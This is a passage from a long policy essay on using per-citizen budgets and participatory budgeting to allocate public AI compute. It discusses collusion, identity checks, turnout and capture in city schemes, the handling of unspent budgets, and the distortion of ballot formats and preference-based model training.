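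Newcomers are at particular risk of being mistaken for colluders. Bernardineli, Zargham and Emmett (2022), in *Colluding Communities or New Markets?*, mapped the donations in Gitcoin's eighth round and found a cluster of donors with few links to other projects. The cluster looked like a collusion ring, but some of the donors may have been newcomers from China, at a time when Gitcoin was trying to attract projects from East Asia. The researchers advised Gitcoin to keep people involved in deciding which donors are colluding.

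Buterin's reply is reasonable for a platform where donors spend their own money and can organise elsewhere, but it is weaker for a public budget. The 15 supporters of the speech model probably know one another and vote alike, but they have no other computer to use. Discounting their credits because they agree would defeat the purpose of giving every citizen the same amount. A government can avoid the problem by using a linear rule, which has no multiplier for coordinated groups to exploit.

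### What a civil registry would solve

Every identity check excludes some genuine people. Gitcoin's *GG22 Allo Builders Advancement Round Retrospective* reports that, of 333 donors in one round, a third received full matching and 6 per cent partial matching because of their identity scores. The other 202 donors' gifts were not matched, and nobody knows how many of those donors were fake.

Gitcoin's fraud team had earlier argued against strict checks with an invented example in which 20 of 100 accounts are fake. A strict check gives 20 accounts a full say and another 20 a partial one, and shuts out the other 60. If the operator instead lets everyone take part and later removes 15 suspicious accounts, two of them genuine, 78 real people and seven fake accounts keep a full say. The team chose the numbers to suit its case, but its argument holds wherever few people have the required documents.

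A government with a good civil registry faces a milder form of this choice because it already knows who nearly all its citizens are and can give each of them one account, which makes fake accounts much harder to create. The registry still contains errors, such as entries for people who have died or moved away. Some residents have no entry or cannot manage the login, so the operator would need an offline alternative for them.

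The registry cannot stop citizens from trading with each other or selling their logins. Someone who buys 50 logins has 50 accounts that pass every check. A year of time on a national supercomputer is worth a great deal, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that identity checks protect a vote only if acquiring the credentials costs more than controlling the result is worth.

### Secret ballots

Secret ballots make votes harder to buy because a seller can take the money and then vote as she likes. For online votes, Buterin recommends a system called MACI, which encrypts ballots so that voters cannot prove how they voted. According to the research agenda *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, MACI resists collusion in theory but is too awkward to use in very large votes. Gitcoin included MACI among the methods in its late 2025 round.

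Letting a voter change her vote in private until the deadline helps protect her from a vote buyer, employer or husband who watches her screen, because the watcher cannot know which ballot will count. Encryption alone does not help in that situation, and neither measure protects her if she has handed over her login.

Secrecy also makes oversight harder. Gitcoin's analysts found rings by studying who gave to whom, but a buyer could use the same records to check whether a seller had kept her side of the bargain. A public operator should keep individual choices secret and let independent auditors inspect the count. The auditors could not see which citizens voted together, but they would have less need to under a linear rule.

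### Would AI agents make coordination cheaper?

Personal AI agents would probably make it easier for large groups to collude, though the evidence for this is indirect. Large groups have trouble colluding mainly because people must find one another, agree on terms and trust strangers to keep their promises. Agents could do all three quickly. For example, forty-five citizens in two groups would struggle to work out that spending six credits on floods and four on speech leaves both groups better off, but their agents could calculate and agree on that split in seconds. Agents could also make reciprocal backing more stable by keeping track of thousands of partners and dropping those who cheat.

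Agents could also weaken secret ballots. When a voter casts her ballot in private, she can lie to a buyer about how she voted. If an agent casts it for her, the buyer can pay her to install an agent he chose, and he no longer needs to see the vote. This is another reason to require each citizen to confirm the final ballot herself.

AI systems would make fake accounts harder to spot on any platform without a registry, because they could give every account its own history and tastes. The fake accounts that targeted Fileverse were detectable because they followed the same script, down to donating to a single project and returning the leftover money to its source. Genuine citizens might also start to look fake if their agents all wrote similar ballots. An operator that discounted similar ballots would then penalise citizens for using the same brand of agent.

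## Who takes part, and who captures the process?

Low turnout makes participatory budgeting easy to capture, meaning that a minority can control the result, even without fake accounts or bribes. The minority may be a well-organised group of residents, but it may also be the officials who write the ballot or decide how much money the vote controls.

### How many people vote

Kraków has the highest turnout of the seven programmes in the table below. In 2025, 84,842 people voted there, a turnout of 12 per cent (Radio Kraków, 2025). Warsaw drew only 55,366 voters in 2026, about 3 per cent of its residents (Super Express, *Kryzys Budżetu Obywatelskiego w Warszawie*). Paris counted 162,395 votes (City of Paris, *Les lauréats 2025*, 2025), and 48,796 people took part in Barcelona (Barcelona City Council, *Participatory Budgets to transform 76 citizen initiatives into real projects*, 2025).

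New York runs a citywide scheme called The People's Money, open to everyone aged 11 or over. The NYC Civic Engagement Commission's *Annual Report* (2025) gives a total of 131,527 votes. NYC Votes' *NYC Made History* reports that 2.2 million people, almost 17 times as many, voted in the 2025 general election, when the city elected a mayor.

Portugal's national scheme is the nearest precedent for a national vote on AI, because science was one of its categories. The government offered €3 million in 2017 and €5 million in 2018. Público (2018) reported 119,703 votes in the second year, 50 per cent more than in the first. But each citizen had two votes, one for national projects and one for regional ones, according to *OPP'2018* (2018), published by FCT, the national science foundation. So between about 60,000 and 120,000 people voted.

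| Programme | Year | Voters or ballots | Share of those eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraków | 2025 | 84,842 | 12% |
| Paris | 2025 | 162,395 | about 8% |
| Warsaw | 2026 | 55,366 | 3% |
| Barcelona | 2025 | 48,796 | about 3% |
| New York (citywide) | 2025 | 131,527 | just under 2% |
| Portugal | 2018 | 60,000–120,000 | 0.7–1.4% |
| São Paulo | 2025 | 6,070 | 0.05% |

The shares for Paris, Barcelona, New York and Portugal are estimates based on population figures, and the Paris estimate assumes one vote per person. Even the higher shares are close to the roughly 7 per cent of residents who use Seattle's vouchers.

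More money does not reliably bring more voters. Warsaw had over 166,000 voters in 2014, and that number has since fallen by two-thirds while the budget grew. Gdańsk also offered more money in 2026 and received fewer votes, according to Trojmiasto.pl's *Budżet Obywatelski 2027 w Gdańsku* (2026).

### What brings people in

Paris raised turnout in its participatory budget from 1.8 per cent in 2014 to 6.5 per cent in 2019 by expanding paper voting. According to the city inspectors' report, *Le budget participatif et son appropriation par les parisiens* (2020), online voters peaked at 45,150 in 2016 and fell to about 39,000 by 2019, while paper voters rose from 47,658 to 104,641 as the city put out more ballot boxes. In 2019 it had 231 boxes, including 70 mobile ones that staff moved between markets, parks, metro exits and school gates. By 2025 it had 505.

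Asking people in person also worked. In 2018 ten canvassers talked with more than 5,200 passers-by for three to six minutes each, and 3,700 of them went straight to the nearest ballot box. The city also increased the number of boxes in the poorer neighbourhoods of the 17th arrondissement from one to three. The boxes in one part of the area collected 2,454 votes in 2019, equal to a fifth of the population of those neighbourhoods, though some voters may have lived elsewhere.

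New York collected 86 per cent of its 2025 votes on paper. It printed ballots in many languages, and nearly a quarter of voters voted in a language other than English. The city also paid 166 organisations to host workshops where residents proposed ideas. Because this money went to organisations, New York's results do not show the effect of paying voters.

Online voting alone has a mixed record on participation. São Paulo's website got 92 per cent of its visits from computers, although people in the city's poorer outskirts mostly use phones to go online. Koszalin, a Polish city of about 100,000, also votes only online, but it counted 8,511 ballots in its latest round, 29 per cent more than a year earlier. Portugal let people vote online or by free text message but reached no more than 1.4 per cent of adults. Turnout in a national vote on compute would probably be closer to Portugal's than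 to Paris's, unless the government paid for people to explain projects such as flood models in person, for example at school gates.

Supporters of participatory budgeting also hope that it makes people more likely to vote in elections. New York's commission surveyed people at the end of its workshops and found that about 70 per cent of those who had doubted they could influence the government no longer doubted it. But only 38 per cent of participants answered, and confidence at the end of a 90-minute workshop is weak evidence of whether someone will vote in an election. In Paris, few people voted regularly even within the scheme. Of the voters whom the inspectors could trace across the rounds from 2016 to 2018, 76 per cent took part once and 6 per cent in all three.

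### Who votes

Neither New York nor Paris publishes its voters' incomes or education. The Paris council asked in 2018 for turnout by occupation, but two years later the inspectors found that nobody had collected the data, so they could only compare neighbourhoods. About 16.5 per cent of Parisians live in the poorer neighbourhoods that the city gives priority, and these neighbourhoods accounted for 16 per cent of voters in 2017 and 18 per cent in 2019. Turnout was lowest in the 6th, 7th and 16th arrondissements, which are among the richest.

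About a third of the €769 million that Parisians allocated in the first ten years of their participatory budget went to poorer neighbourhoods, according to the City of Paris' *11ème édition du Budget Participatif* (2025). The city worked towards this with extra ballot boxes, canvassers and paid help for people drafting proposals. It did better than Seattle, where richer residents responded more to the city's vouchers. But the well-off residents of poor neighbourhoods may be the ones who vote.

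The evidence on age and sex is more direct. Women cast 56 per cent of the votes in Kraków. In New York, they made up 58 per cent of respondents to an optional survey, which 73 per cent of voters completed. People aged 25 to 54 were over-represented among online voters in Paris, while the young and the over-75s were under-represented. New York did much better at attracting the young, with 18 per cent of survey respondents aged 11 to 17. About 30 per cent of respondents were Black, a larger share than in the city's population.

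The recorded ages of voters in Warsaw start at zero. Pabulib suggests that parents are voting for their small children, which the rules allow for anyone under 13 with a guardian's consent. If a public AI system gave every child a budget on the same terms, a couple with three children would control five budgets.

*Exploring AI Capabilities in Participatory Budgeting within Smart Cities* (Sousa, Silva and colleagues, 2025) states that wealthier central districts of São Paulo take part much more than the outskirts. But it also reports an average of 320 votes per district on the outskirts and 85 in the centre, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim.

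### How 3,000 people can decide for a million

Suppose a city has a million residents and 3 per cent of them vote. A group of 3,000 who all vote then casts a tenth of the 30,000 ballots, although it makes up 0.3 per cent of the population. If half the city voted, the same group would cast 0.6 per cent of the ballots.

The Method of Equal Shares limits the damage but does not prevent it. If only 30,000 people vote, the budget is divided among them, and the 3,000 control a tenth of it. Under the greedy rule, the 3,000 could spend the whole budget if the other 27,000 scattered their votes so widely that no other project received 3,000 votes.

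The people who abstain are those whom nobody contacted or who had no project of their own on the ballot. Low turnout would do little harm under Equal Shares if abstainers were instead a random sample, as in Fairstein and colleagues' test.

### Groups that turn out their supporters

Schools, libraries and clubs have lists of people they can contact, and a small lead is often enough to win. In Elbląg, a Polish city where 10,752 people voted in October 2026, each resident could back one of 29 citywide projects. A project for a technical school complex won by two votes, according to portEl.pl's *Znamy wyniki głosowania w XV edycji Budżetu Obywatelskiego*. Radio Kraków reported that the most popular project in Tarnów paid for e-books, new books and literary events at the city's public library. It received 974 votes, from fewer than 1% of residents.

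A national vote can go the same way. The winner in Portugal in 2018 was a €250,000 fair for sweets and pastries in the village of Vale de Domingos, which probably needed a determined effort to collect votes to beat 690 other projects. Second and third places went to "Portugal without bullfights" and "Bullfighting for all", so taxpayers had to fund two campaigns with opposite aims.

Some of this is ordinary participation. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, school students cast over 1,000 of the more than 10,000 votes in 2026, according to The Harvard Independent, and few of them had any other vote on public spending. A school that turns out its pupils and their parents breaks no rule. But a library or school can win money for its ordinary running costs, while a need shared by people who belong to no institution has nobody to campaign for it.

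Piotrków Trybunalski, also in Poland, puts preschools, schools and allotment gardens in categories of their own, as the city's list of proposals for 2026 shows. This stops schools from beating every other kind of project, but it also guarantees them some money. A public AI system could likewise give universities their own category, since they have tens of thousands of students to mobilise and want compute for themselves.

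### Officials who write the list

Officials can shape the result before anyone votes. New Yorkers submitted more than 3,700 ideas in the 2025 round. Staff checked which were eligible, and 437 went on to the borough assemblies, groups of volunteers chosen by lot who pick the final ballot. The assemblies met for 20 hours and cut the list to 46. Most of the reduction happened during the staff review, though some of the ideas dropped there may have been duplicates.

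Paris went further and, from 2017, refused all new proposals to redesign streets and squares, including cycle lanes and wider pavements, because its roads department was behind on the projects residents had already chosen. The share of proposals about residents' surroundings then fell. Officials also merged similar proposals. People who hardly recognised their idea in the merged version did little or no campaigning for it, so a merger could weaken a proposal that no one had rejected.

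In São Paulo, local councils and city officials control the process at several stages. Elected local councils choose ten proposals from residents in each of 32 districts and add five of their own. City departments then test whether these are feasible, and in 2025 they ruled out 30 per cent. Anything that costs more than 10 million reais fails automatically. After the vote, officials rewrite the winning proposals in budget language, so that "build daycare center" becomes "expansion of daycare network". The new wording makes it harder for residents to check whether the city delivered what they voted for, because almost any spending on daycare would count as expanding the network.

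The city introduced appeals in 2025. Councils lodged 217, all handled by a unit of seven civil servants, and won 18 per cent of them, so the feasibility checks contained errors. But 73 per cent of the appeals came from districts with better-organised councils, which suggests that appeals of this kind mostly protect people who already know how to use them.

### Governments that starve or ignore the vote

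Brazil's cities were an international model for participatory budgeting in the 1990s and 2000s. Sousa and colleagues describe a marked decline since then in both the number of cities using it and the number of people taking part.

| Year | Votes | Proposals chosen | Commitments by city agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 43,000 | 163 | 70 |
| 2022 | 24,578 | 162 | 84 |
| 2023 | 12,005 | 170 | 89 |
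| 2024 | 15,328 | 192 | 111 |
| 2025 | 6,070 | 116 | 83 |

The vote Sousa and colleagues describe is not binding. Until 2025, the chosen proposals had no dedicated budget and competed with everything else the city wanted to do. Over the first four years, residents chose 687 proposals and the agencies made 354 commitments. A commitment did not guarantee that the work would be finished. Maintenance works were 89 per cent complete according to official records for 2024, but site inspections confirmed only 37 per cent.

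In 2025 the city set aside 10 million reais for each district, and commitments rose to 72 per cent of chosen proposals, but turnout fell by 60 per cent. A person interviewed for the study gave distrust as one explanation, along with poor publicity and lack of internet access. Residents who had seen half their choices not taken up may well need more than one budget before they take part again.

New York has kept its scheme running on small budgets of $5 million in the first round, $3.5 million in the second and $4 million (about 47 cents per resident) in the third. The city's council districts hold a separate vote on how to spend $30 million, in which The Fulcrum reported over 93,000 ballots.

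A government can also keep the budget large but spend it on things it was going to buy anyway. The Council of Europe notes that some Paris projects cover spending the city already plans regularly, such as school renovation, and the 2025 winners included a good deal of it. Residents then decide which schools are renovated first, which gives them some influence, but less than the size of the budget implies.

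### Which route would be strongest for public AI?

Controlling the list of projects would probably be the most effective way to capture a vote on AI, because voters could not check it. Residents who hear that a playground is too expensive can ask what the next town paid, but hardly anyone could challenge a claim that a model lacks suitable data or needs another 50 GPU-hours. In the invented town, the 15 supporters of the speech model together have exactly the 150 GPU-hours it needs. If the staff put the figure at 160, the project fails under Equal Shares without a completion rule, even if nobody has rejected it.

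The people making these estimates would often have an interest in the result. A national laboratory that wants to continue a project has reason to give it a low estimate, and a company that supplies hardware or models has reason to favour tasks that suit its products. Proposals can also come from the field that hopes to benefit. In Portugal's science category, academics and scientists played a large part in writing and presenting the proposals. They were the people best able to do it, but a patient or a farmer might have asked for something else.

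A ministry could almost as easily leave the scheme with little to decide. It could give citizens 1 per cent of a supercomputer's hours and call the result public control, or fill the ballot with work it had already scheduled. The small share would at least be visible if the operator published the total hours. Mobilisation would probably do less harm, because Equal Shares limits a mobilised group to its share of the ballots, while no counting rule can restore a project that never reached the ballot.

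An operator could therefore pay a second laboratory with no stake in the projects to estimate the hours needed for any popular proposal that the operator's own staff rejected. It could also let a panel chosen by lot decide between feasible proposals, as New York does, provided the panel also sees the proposals that staff removed.

### What should happen to unspent budgets?

Even with an honest list, the town still has to decide what to do with the budgets of people who do not vote. Suppose that only 30 of its 100 citizens spend their ten hours, leaving 700 hours unspent. These voters are 11 of the 55 people in the majority, nine of the 30 who support flood forecasting and ten of the 15 who want the speech model. The table shows how many hours each cause would get if every voter's hours went to her own group's projects.

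| Treatment of the 700 hours | Majority's two projects | Flood forecasting | Speech model | Left to officials | Who gains influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Everyone votes) | 550 | 300 | 150 | 0 | |
| Let them lapse | 110 | 90 | 100 | 700 | Officials |
| Spread them like the spent ones | 367 | 300 | 333 | 0 | People who vote |
| Reweight by age | 425 | 275 | 300 | 0 | Voters from groups that seldom vote |
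| Give them to a panel | 495 | 300 | 205 | 0 | Panel members |

If the unclaimed hours lapse, each voter still directs an equal budget of ten hours, but the operator will use the rest. Officials who gain 700 hours from low turnout have little reason to pay for ballot boxes. In São Paulo, local councils reassign money left over in their districts without a transparent account of where it goes, according to one of the study's interviewees.

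Equal Shares already spreads the unspent hours when it divides the full budget among voters. Each of the 30 voters now directs 33 hours. The speech group does best because two-thirds of its members voted, and it ends up with more than twice the hours its project needs.

Reweighting is meant to correct for uneven turnout. Suppose half the town is under 45, but only ten of the 30 voters are. The operator gives each half of the town 500 hours, so a younger voter directs 50 and an older one 25. If six of the ten younger voters belong to the majority and two to each of the other groups, the majority's total rises from 367 to 425. The speech model still gets twice its share, because its supporters were more eager to vote than other people of the same age. Weights can only correct for what the operator measures. They also give one young activist the hours of four other young people who may want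 something different, and they require personal details that the operator would have to keep separate from the ballots.

Cities usually reweight by place. Barcelona divides its €30 million among districts by income, population and area, according to Barcelona City Council's *Nearly 30,000 people take part in the prioritisation stage*. New York uses population and poverty, which gave the Bronx $1 million for 29,326 votes and Staten Island $190,000 for 11,310. Each vote therefore directed about $34 in the Bronx and about $17 on Staten Island. São Paulo gives every district the same amount, whatever its size or wealth. Based on the study's averages, a vote in the centre directed nearly four times as much money as one on the outskirts.

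A panel chosen by lot comes closest to the full-turnout result in this example. If its members divide the 700 hours as the whole town would, the speech model gets 205 hours. That is still more than it would get under full turnout, because the model's supporters are counted once as voters and again through the panel. A panel that matched only the 70 abstainers would reproduce the full-turnout result exactly, but recruiting one would be difficult, since people who skip a short vote are unlikely to give up several evenings. New York filled its 107 assembly places from about 1,500 volunteers.

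The panel also gains power as turnout falls. In the town, 20 panel members would each direct 35 hours, while each voter would direct ten. At Warsaw's turnout, the panel would control 97 per cent of the hours. An operator that expects turnout that low should decide before the vote how much the panel may allocate, because once the ballots are in, every group can work out which way of handling the unspent hours favours it.

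## Do budgets say more than ranked ballots?

A ranked ballot records the order of a voter's preferences but not their strength, so a majority with a faint preference can beat a minority with a strong one. Suppose 100 citizens must choose between tasks A and B for an AI system, and each citizen's values for the two tasks add up to 1. Fifty-one citizens value A at 0.51 and B at 0.49, and the other 49 value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins by 51 votes to 49, although its total value is about 26 (51 × 0.51) and B's is about 74 (51 × 0.49 + 49 × 1).

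The town could therefore have had 2.8 times as much benefit. A voting rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total benefit to the benefit the rule delivers from the information on its ballots. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best result. Majority voting between two tasks has a distortion of 3. The town would approach that ratio if the majority shrank to just over half and were almost indifferent between the tasks.

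### When a budget reveals nothing more

Suppose each citizen instead gets 100 credits to divide between A and B, and the task with more credits wins. If everyone divides them honestly, B wins by 7,399 to 2,601. But each of the 51 still prefers A, and giving credits to B can only reduce A's chances, so those who are self-interested put all 100 on A. If all 51 do this and the 49 put all of theirs on B, A wins by 5,100 to 4,900, and the credits provide no more information than a ranking would.

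Quadratic voting doesn't help here, because credits have no other use and she still has no reason to hold any back.

A second question gives her a reason to save credits. Suppose the town also chooses between C and D. The 51 value C at 1 and D at 0, while the 49 value C at 0.4 and D at 0.6. If both contests look equally close, the 51 do best by spending their credits on C, and the 49 by spending theirs on B. B and C then win, with a total value of 145, whereas two separate majority votes would have chosen A and C, with a total value of 97.

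If every vote takes the same number of credits, each of the 49 spends everything on B, so her votes don't show how much she cares about D. Under quadratic voting, she would buy about ten votes for B and two for D, because she has five times as much at stake in the first question. Even then, because everyone gets the same number of credits, the votes cannot show that one citizen has more at stake overall than another.

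### How badly can each ballot go wrong?

Worst-case distortion grows with the number of projects, at a rate that depends on the ballot. In *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues (2021) compared several ballots, pairing each with the counting rule that keeps its distortion lowest. They assume that a voter's values for all m projects add up to 1 and that her benefit is the sum of her values for the funded projects. Under these assumptions, funding one project at random has a distortion of at most m, so a ballot is useful only if it achieves a lower distortion than that.

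One of their ballots, threshold approval, is new to this comparison. Voters tick every project whose value to them reaches a level set by the operator. For example, the operator might ask, "If you had 1,000 points to divide among these projects, which would get at least 100?" The table shows how distortion grows with m, leaving out constant factors.

| Ballot | If the counting rule may use chance | If it may not |
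|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | m | at least 2ᵐ/√m |
| Ranking by value | between √m and √m × log m | m² |
| Ranking by value for money | between √m and √m × log m | no limit |
| Threshold approval, fixed threshold | at least √m | at most m², with the threshold at 1/m |
| Threshold approval, random threshold | between log m/log log m and (log m)² | not studied |

Rankings by value do better than knapsack ballots in both columns, although knapsack ballots make people think about costs. They do better because knapsack ballots don't record second choices. Suppose each of ten tasks needs the town's whole budget, so a citizen can choose only one on a knapsack ballot, and ten citizens choose each task. The ten who choose the antibiotic search value it at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 90 each value the antibiotic search and their own choice at 0.5, and everything else at 0. The antibiotic search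 is worth 55 in total and every other task is worth 5, but the knapsack ballots show a ten-way tie. On ranked ballots, everyone would put the antibiotic search first or second.

If tasks are cheaper, so that each of the ten needs a fifth of the budget, a citizen can pick five, but her ballot doesn't show whether she cares about all five or just one. Suppose equal numbers of citizens choose each of the 252 possible combinations. In the worst case, the winner is worth something only to the people who chose exactly that combination, while half the town cares about a single task outside it. The best combination is then at least 126 times as good as the winning one. A ranking would have shown each citizen's favourite task, though no real vote would turn out this badly.

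Unlike rankings, threshold approvals can show the size of the gap between first and second place. A fixed threshold shows only part of it, because tasks that deserve 100 and 900 points both get a tick. The operator can instead draw the threshold at random from a series in which each level is double the last. Even a long list of tasks needs only a short series, so the draw has a fair chance of landing on a level that separates the best task from the rest.

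These growth rates are a poor guide for short lists. Benadè and colleagues prove a guarantee of 2 + 16(log₂ m)² for random thresholds, which improves on choosing at random only when there are more than about 1,900 tasks. *Submodular Participatory Budgeting* (2024) reports a lower distortion for threshold approvals, but for the 33 Genesis challenges it is more useful to know how the ballots perform in ordinary cases.

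Benadè and colleagues tested this with real ballots from two Boston votes, each with ten projects. They drew random values consistent with the ballots and compared the results with the best possible ones. Their deterministic counting rules lost only 2 to 3 per cent of the possible benefit. Threshold approvals lost the least, and knapsack ballots did worse than the other kinds. The greedy rule with four approvals per voter did worst. But the simulated electorates had only five to ten voters, and the researchers set the approval threshold using other votes from the same data, which gave that ballot an advantage.

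Knapsack ballots look better if voters' benefit depends only on how much the result overlaps with their own selection. In that case, voters have no reason to lie, according to *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020). Benadè and colleagues object that people usually get some benefit from projects that did not fit into their selection. For example, a citizen who has no hours left for flood forecasting after choosing the antibiotic search would still benefit from a flood warning.

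The assumption that everyone's values add up to 1 also matters, because it has much the same effect as an equal budget. In the invented town, each member of the majority likes two projects, so she would value each at 0.5. Funding both scores 55, while funding one of them together with flood forecasting and the speech model scores 72.5. When each supported project counted as one full unit, the majority's two projects won 110 to 100. Low distortion therefore doesn't establish whether a ballot treats minorities fairly, because the answer depends on how we compare people's benefits.

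### Credits and rating scales

Governments could also ask people directly how strongly they feel. Most surveys use a Likert scale, which runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) note in *Quadratic Voting in the Wild* that the attitudes it measures are fairly stable over time, especially on prominent issues. But people can say they strongly agree without giving anything up. According to *How much do voters care about policies?*, a summary from IAST, a research institute in Toulouse, asking separately how important each issue is has the same weakness, because people can call everything important.

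In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2025) randomly assigned Americans to a Likert survey, a Likert survey with added questions about importance, or a quadratic survey, which gave people a fixed budget for buying votes for or against each policy. A later paper co-written by Chen summarises this line of research as showing that quadratic surveys better identify the issues people care about most and produce fewer meaningless extreme answers.

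Capturing preferences better than a Likert scale may take both a budget and rising prices per vote. Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) found that neither a budget with a constant price per vote nor rising prices without a budget differed significantly from a Likert scale in how well it captured preferences. These results are preliminary, and a small experiment can miss a real difference. If they hold up, asking citizens to divide 100 points among research areas might give an operator little more information than an ordinary survey.

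Better information is useful only if it changes decisions. In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias tested whether it does in Brisbane, Australia. The local councillor who sponsored the trial wanted an alternative to rating scales because many people mark "strongly agree" for everything, according to Westender's *Councillor to use unconventional survey methodology to canvas some controversial questions*. Residents of randomly chosen suburbs filled in a quadratic survey on ten policy questions, and residents of the other suburbs filled in a Likert survey. The researchers sent about 26 city councillors summaries of either the quadratic or the Likert results, then observed how they voted.

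Where residents' support for a policy was ten points higher, councillors' support was about 7.4 points higher if they had received quadratic survey results and 7.1 points higher if they had received Likert results. That difference is far too small to detect with so few councillors. Every group of councillors received survey results, so the study can't show that either kind influenced them. They may have already agreed with residents, or followed their parties.

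This is weak evidence against quadratic ballots for a public AI system, because councillors can ignore a survey, while an operator that has promised to follow a budget vote must act on the result. The Brisbane trial is a better guide to what would happen if citizens' budgets were only advice to a ministry, in which case the extra effort of a quadratic ballot might make no difference.

### The closest experiment on AI

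Inclusive.AI is a platform on which people discuss how an AI model should behave and then vote on it. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*, tested it with 177 people, 102 from countries such as Bangladesh, India and Nigeria and 75 blind people in the United States. Participants considered what an image generator should do when someone asks for "a nurse helping a CEO", since it tended to draw the nurse as a woman and the CEO as a man. They could discuss this with an AI agent and with one another before voting on four options: leave the model alone, use more information about the user, track and apply the user's preferences, or add specific tags to requests.

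The researchers randomly assigned each participant to quadratic or "ranked" voting. In half the groups, everyone received the same number of tokens, while in the other half, a fifth of the people held four-fifths of the tokens. Participants in the "ranked" vote divided their tokens among the options, and each token counted as one vote. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of budget, and it cannot show whether either is better than a ranked ballot.

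The voting method seems to have shifted some tokens in the first group of 102. Quadratic voters put about 15 per cent of their tokens on using more information about the user, compared with about 27 per cent for the others. The overall difference between the methods had a p-value of 0.022, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2 per cent of the time. But tracking users' preferences had the largest average share of tokens under all four versions of the vote, so the shift was mostly among less popular options.

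When the researchers allowed the effect of the voting method to vary with the distribution of tokens, the p-value rose to 0.107, above the usual limit of 0.05. This test is demanding for a sample of 102 people, and it found no sign that the effect varied. *Inclusive.AI*, an earlier report by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues that counted 183 participants, suggests that a larger sample might make the effect significant again. The results for blind participants are a stronger reason for doubt, because the method had no detectable effect on them even in the simpler test (p = 0.37).

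Participants' opinions of the process were mixed too. On average, quadratic voters rated their method about 0.4 points fairer on a five-point scale. But they gave lower scores for participatory democracy and civil liberties, and probably for liberal democracy and judicial constraints on the executive. The survey asked for 23 such ratings, so about one difference would be expected to look significant by chance. It is also unclear what people meant when they rated a vote about image generation on judicial constraints. The fairness result is encouraging for quadratic voting, but it isn't a strong enough basis for an operator to choose a ballot.

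### What is lost when people compare two answers

Developers already use a very short ranked ballot to train language models. They show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more of what people prefer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much total benefit this can lose when users disagree. In their model, a user values each answer somewhere between 0 and 1 and picks answer x over answer y with probability

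1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

where u is her value for an answer and β measures how reliably her choices follow her values.

Occasional inconsistency in citizens' choices is useful because it shows how strong their preferences are. In the example of 100 citizens choosing between A and B, with β set to 5, each of the 51 is nearly indifferent and picks A only 52 per cent of the time. Each of the 49 picks B more than 99 per cent of the time. A therefore wins only 27 per cent of all comparisons, and the operator correctly chooses B. A ranking loses this information because it records weak and strong preferences in the same way.

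But the comparisons only partly capture how strongly people prefer an answer. Suppose 20 of 100 users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 80 value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With β at 5, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and the other answers tie with one another. The results therefore don't distinguish A from the others, even though A is worth 20 in total and each of the others is worth 8. This happens because the probability of a choice can't exceed 100 per cent, so someone who cares ten times as much has less than ten times the effect.

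Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

however many users take part. This is about 2.5 when β is 5, and roughly β/2 when β is large. Asking each user for more comparisons could help in principle, but not under any method that avoids favouring options which lose to every other option head to head. Most people would want a voting rule to avoid those.

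Distortion also depends on how developers combine the comparisons. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits one set of scores to everyone's choices, as if a single typical user had made them all. When β is large, its distortion can be at least about twice the unavoidable minimum. Developers also normally require the trained model to stay close to the original one, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat on average. Using the same comparisons, it achieves the minimum distortion in every case Gölz and colleagues studied.

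Asking people for more detailed preferences may help more than finding a better way to count their rankings. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that people preferred models trained on information about how much better one answer was than another. It suggests future work could ask people what they would pay for each answer out of a fixed budget, which would be a per-capita budget for training a model.

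A model that serves each person separately can give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that learns different answers for different groups, even when the groups overlap. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, it reduced the average distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08. The method would help when citizens spend GPU-hours on their own tasks, but not when they decide whether the town should run the antibiotic search, because that decision applies to everyone.

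### Which ballot should an operator use?

Ranking 33 projects is much harder than ranking a few. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (2024) explains that the Stanford voting platform lets cities ask for only a voter's top few projects because a full ranking is considered burdensome. Budgets require more arithmetic and leave more room for mistakes. In the comparison of ballot formats with 1,800 people, the ballot that asked people to divide 100 points had the most failed memory checks. Many Californians concentrated their quadratic votes more than their own priorities justified. Threshold approvals would still require voters to imagine dividing 1,000 points, though not to write the division down. Benadè and colleagues did not test how hard people find these approvals.

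An operator also has to explain the result to people whose projects lost. Most people can understand that a project lost because fewer people ranked it highly. A loss is harder to explain when the project's supporters spread their credits too thinly, and harder still when the project would have won with a different random threshold. City officials told Benadè and colleagues that they were reluctant to use any rules involving chance. A random threshold would be easier to defend in a survey that helps an operator compare thousands of small computing jobs than in a public vote on a cancer model.

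An ordinary vote is enough for a single choice between two tasks, since credits add complexity without revealing more. If the town is choosing among a handful of whole projects, a short ranking is probably better, especially where people have second choices they would be happy with. The ranking also remains usable if a project turns out to need fewer hours, provided voters ranked the projects by value rather than value for money. The majority need not control all the hours, because the operator can still give each voter an equal share of them when it counts the ballots.

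Quadratic credits are more promising when citizens decide several separate questions at once and small groups care intensely about different ones. The speech model's supporters could then save their credits for the question that affects them.

An operator that needs to know how to divide processor time has to ask citizens for amounts. A ranking that puts medicine above floods is consistent with giving medicine 51 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. Percentage ballots record the split each citizen wants, and combining them using a median rule with phantom ballots removes much of the reason to exaggerate. The ballots do not show whether one citizen cares more about medicine than her neighbour does, but an operator dividing 1,000 hours may not need to know that.

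## Do budgets do better than deliberative panels?

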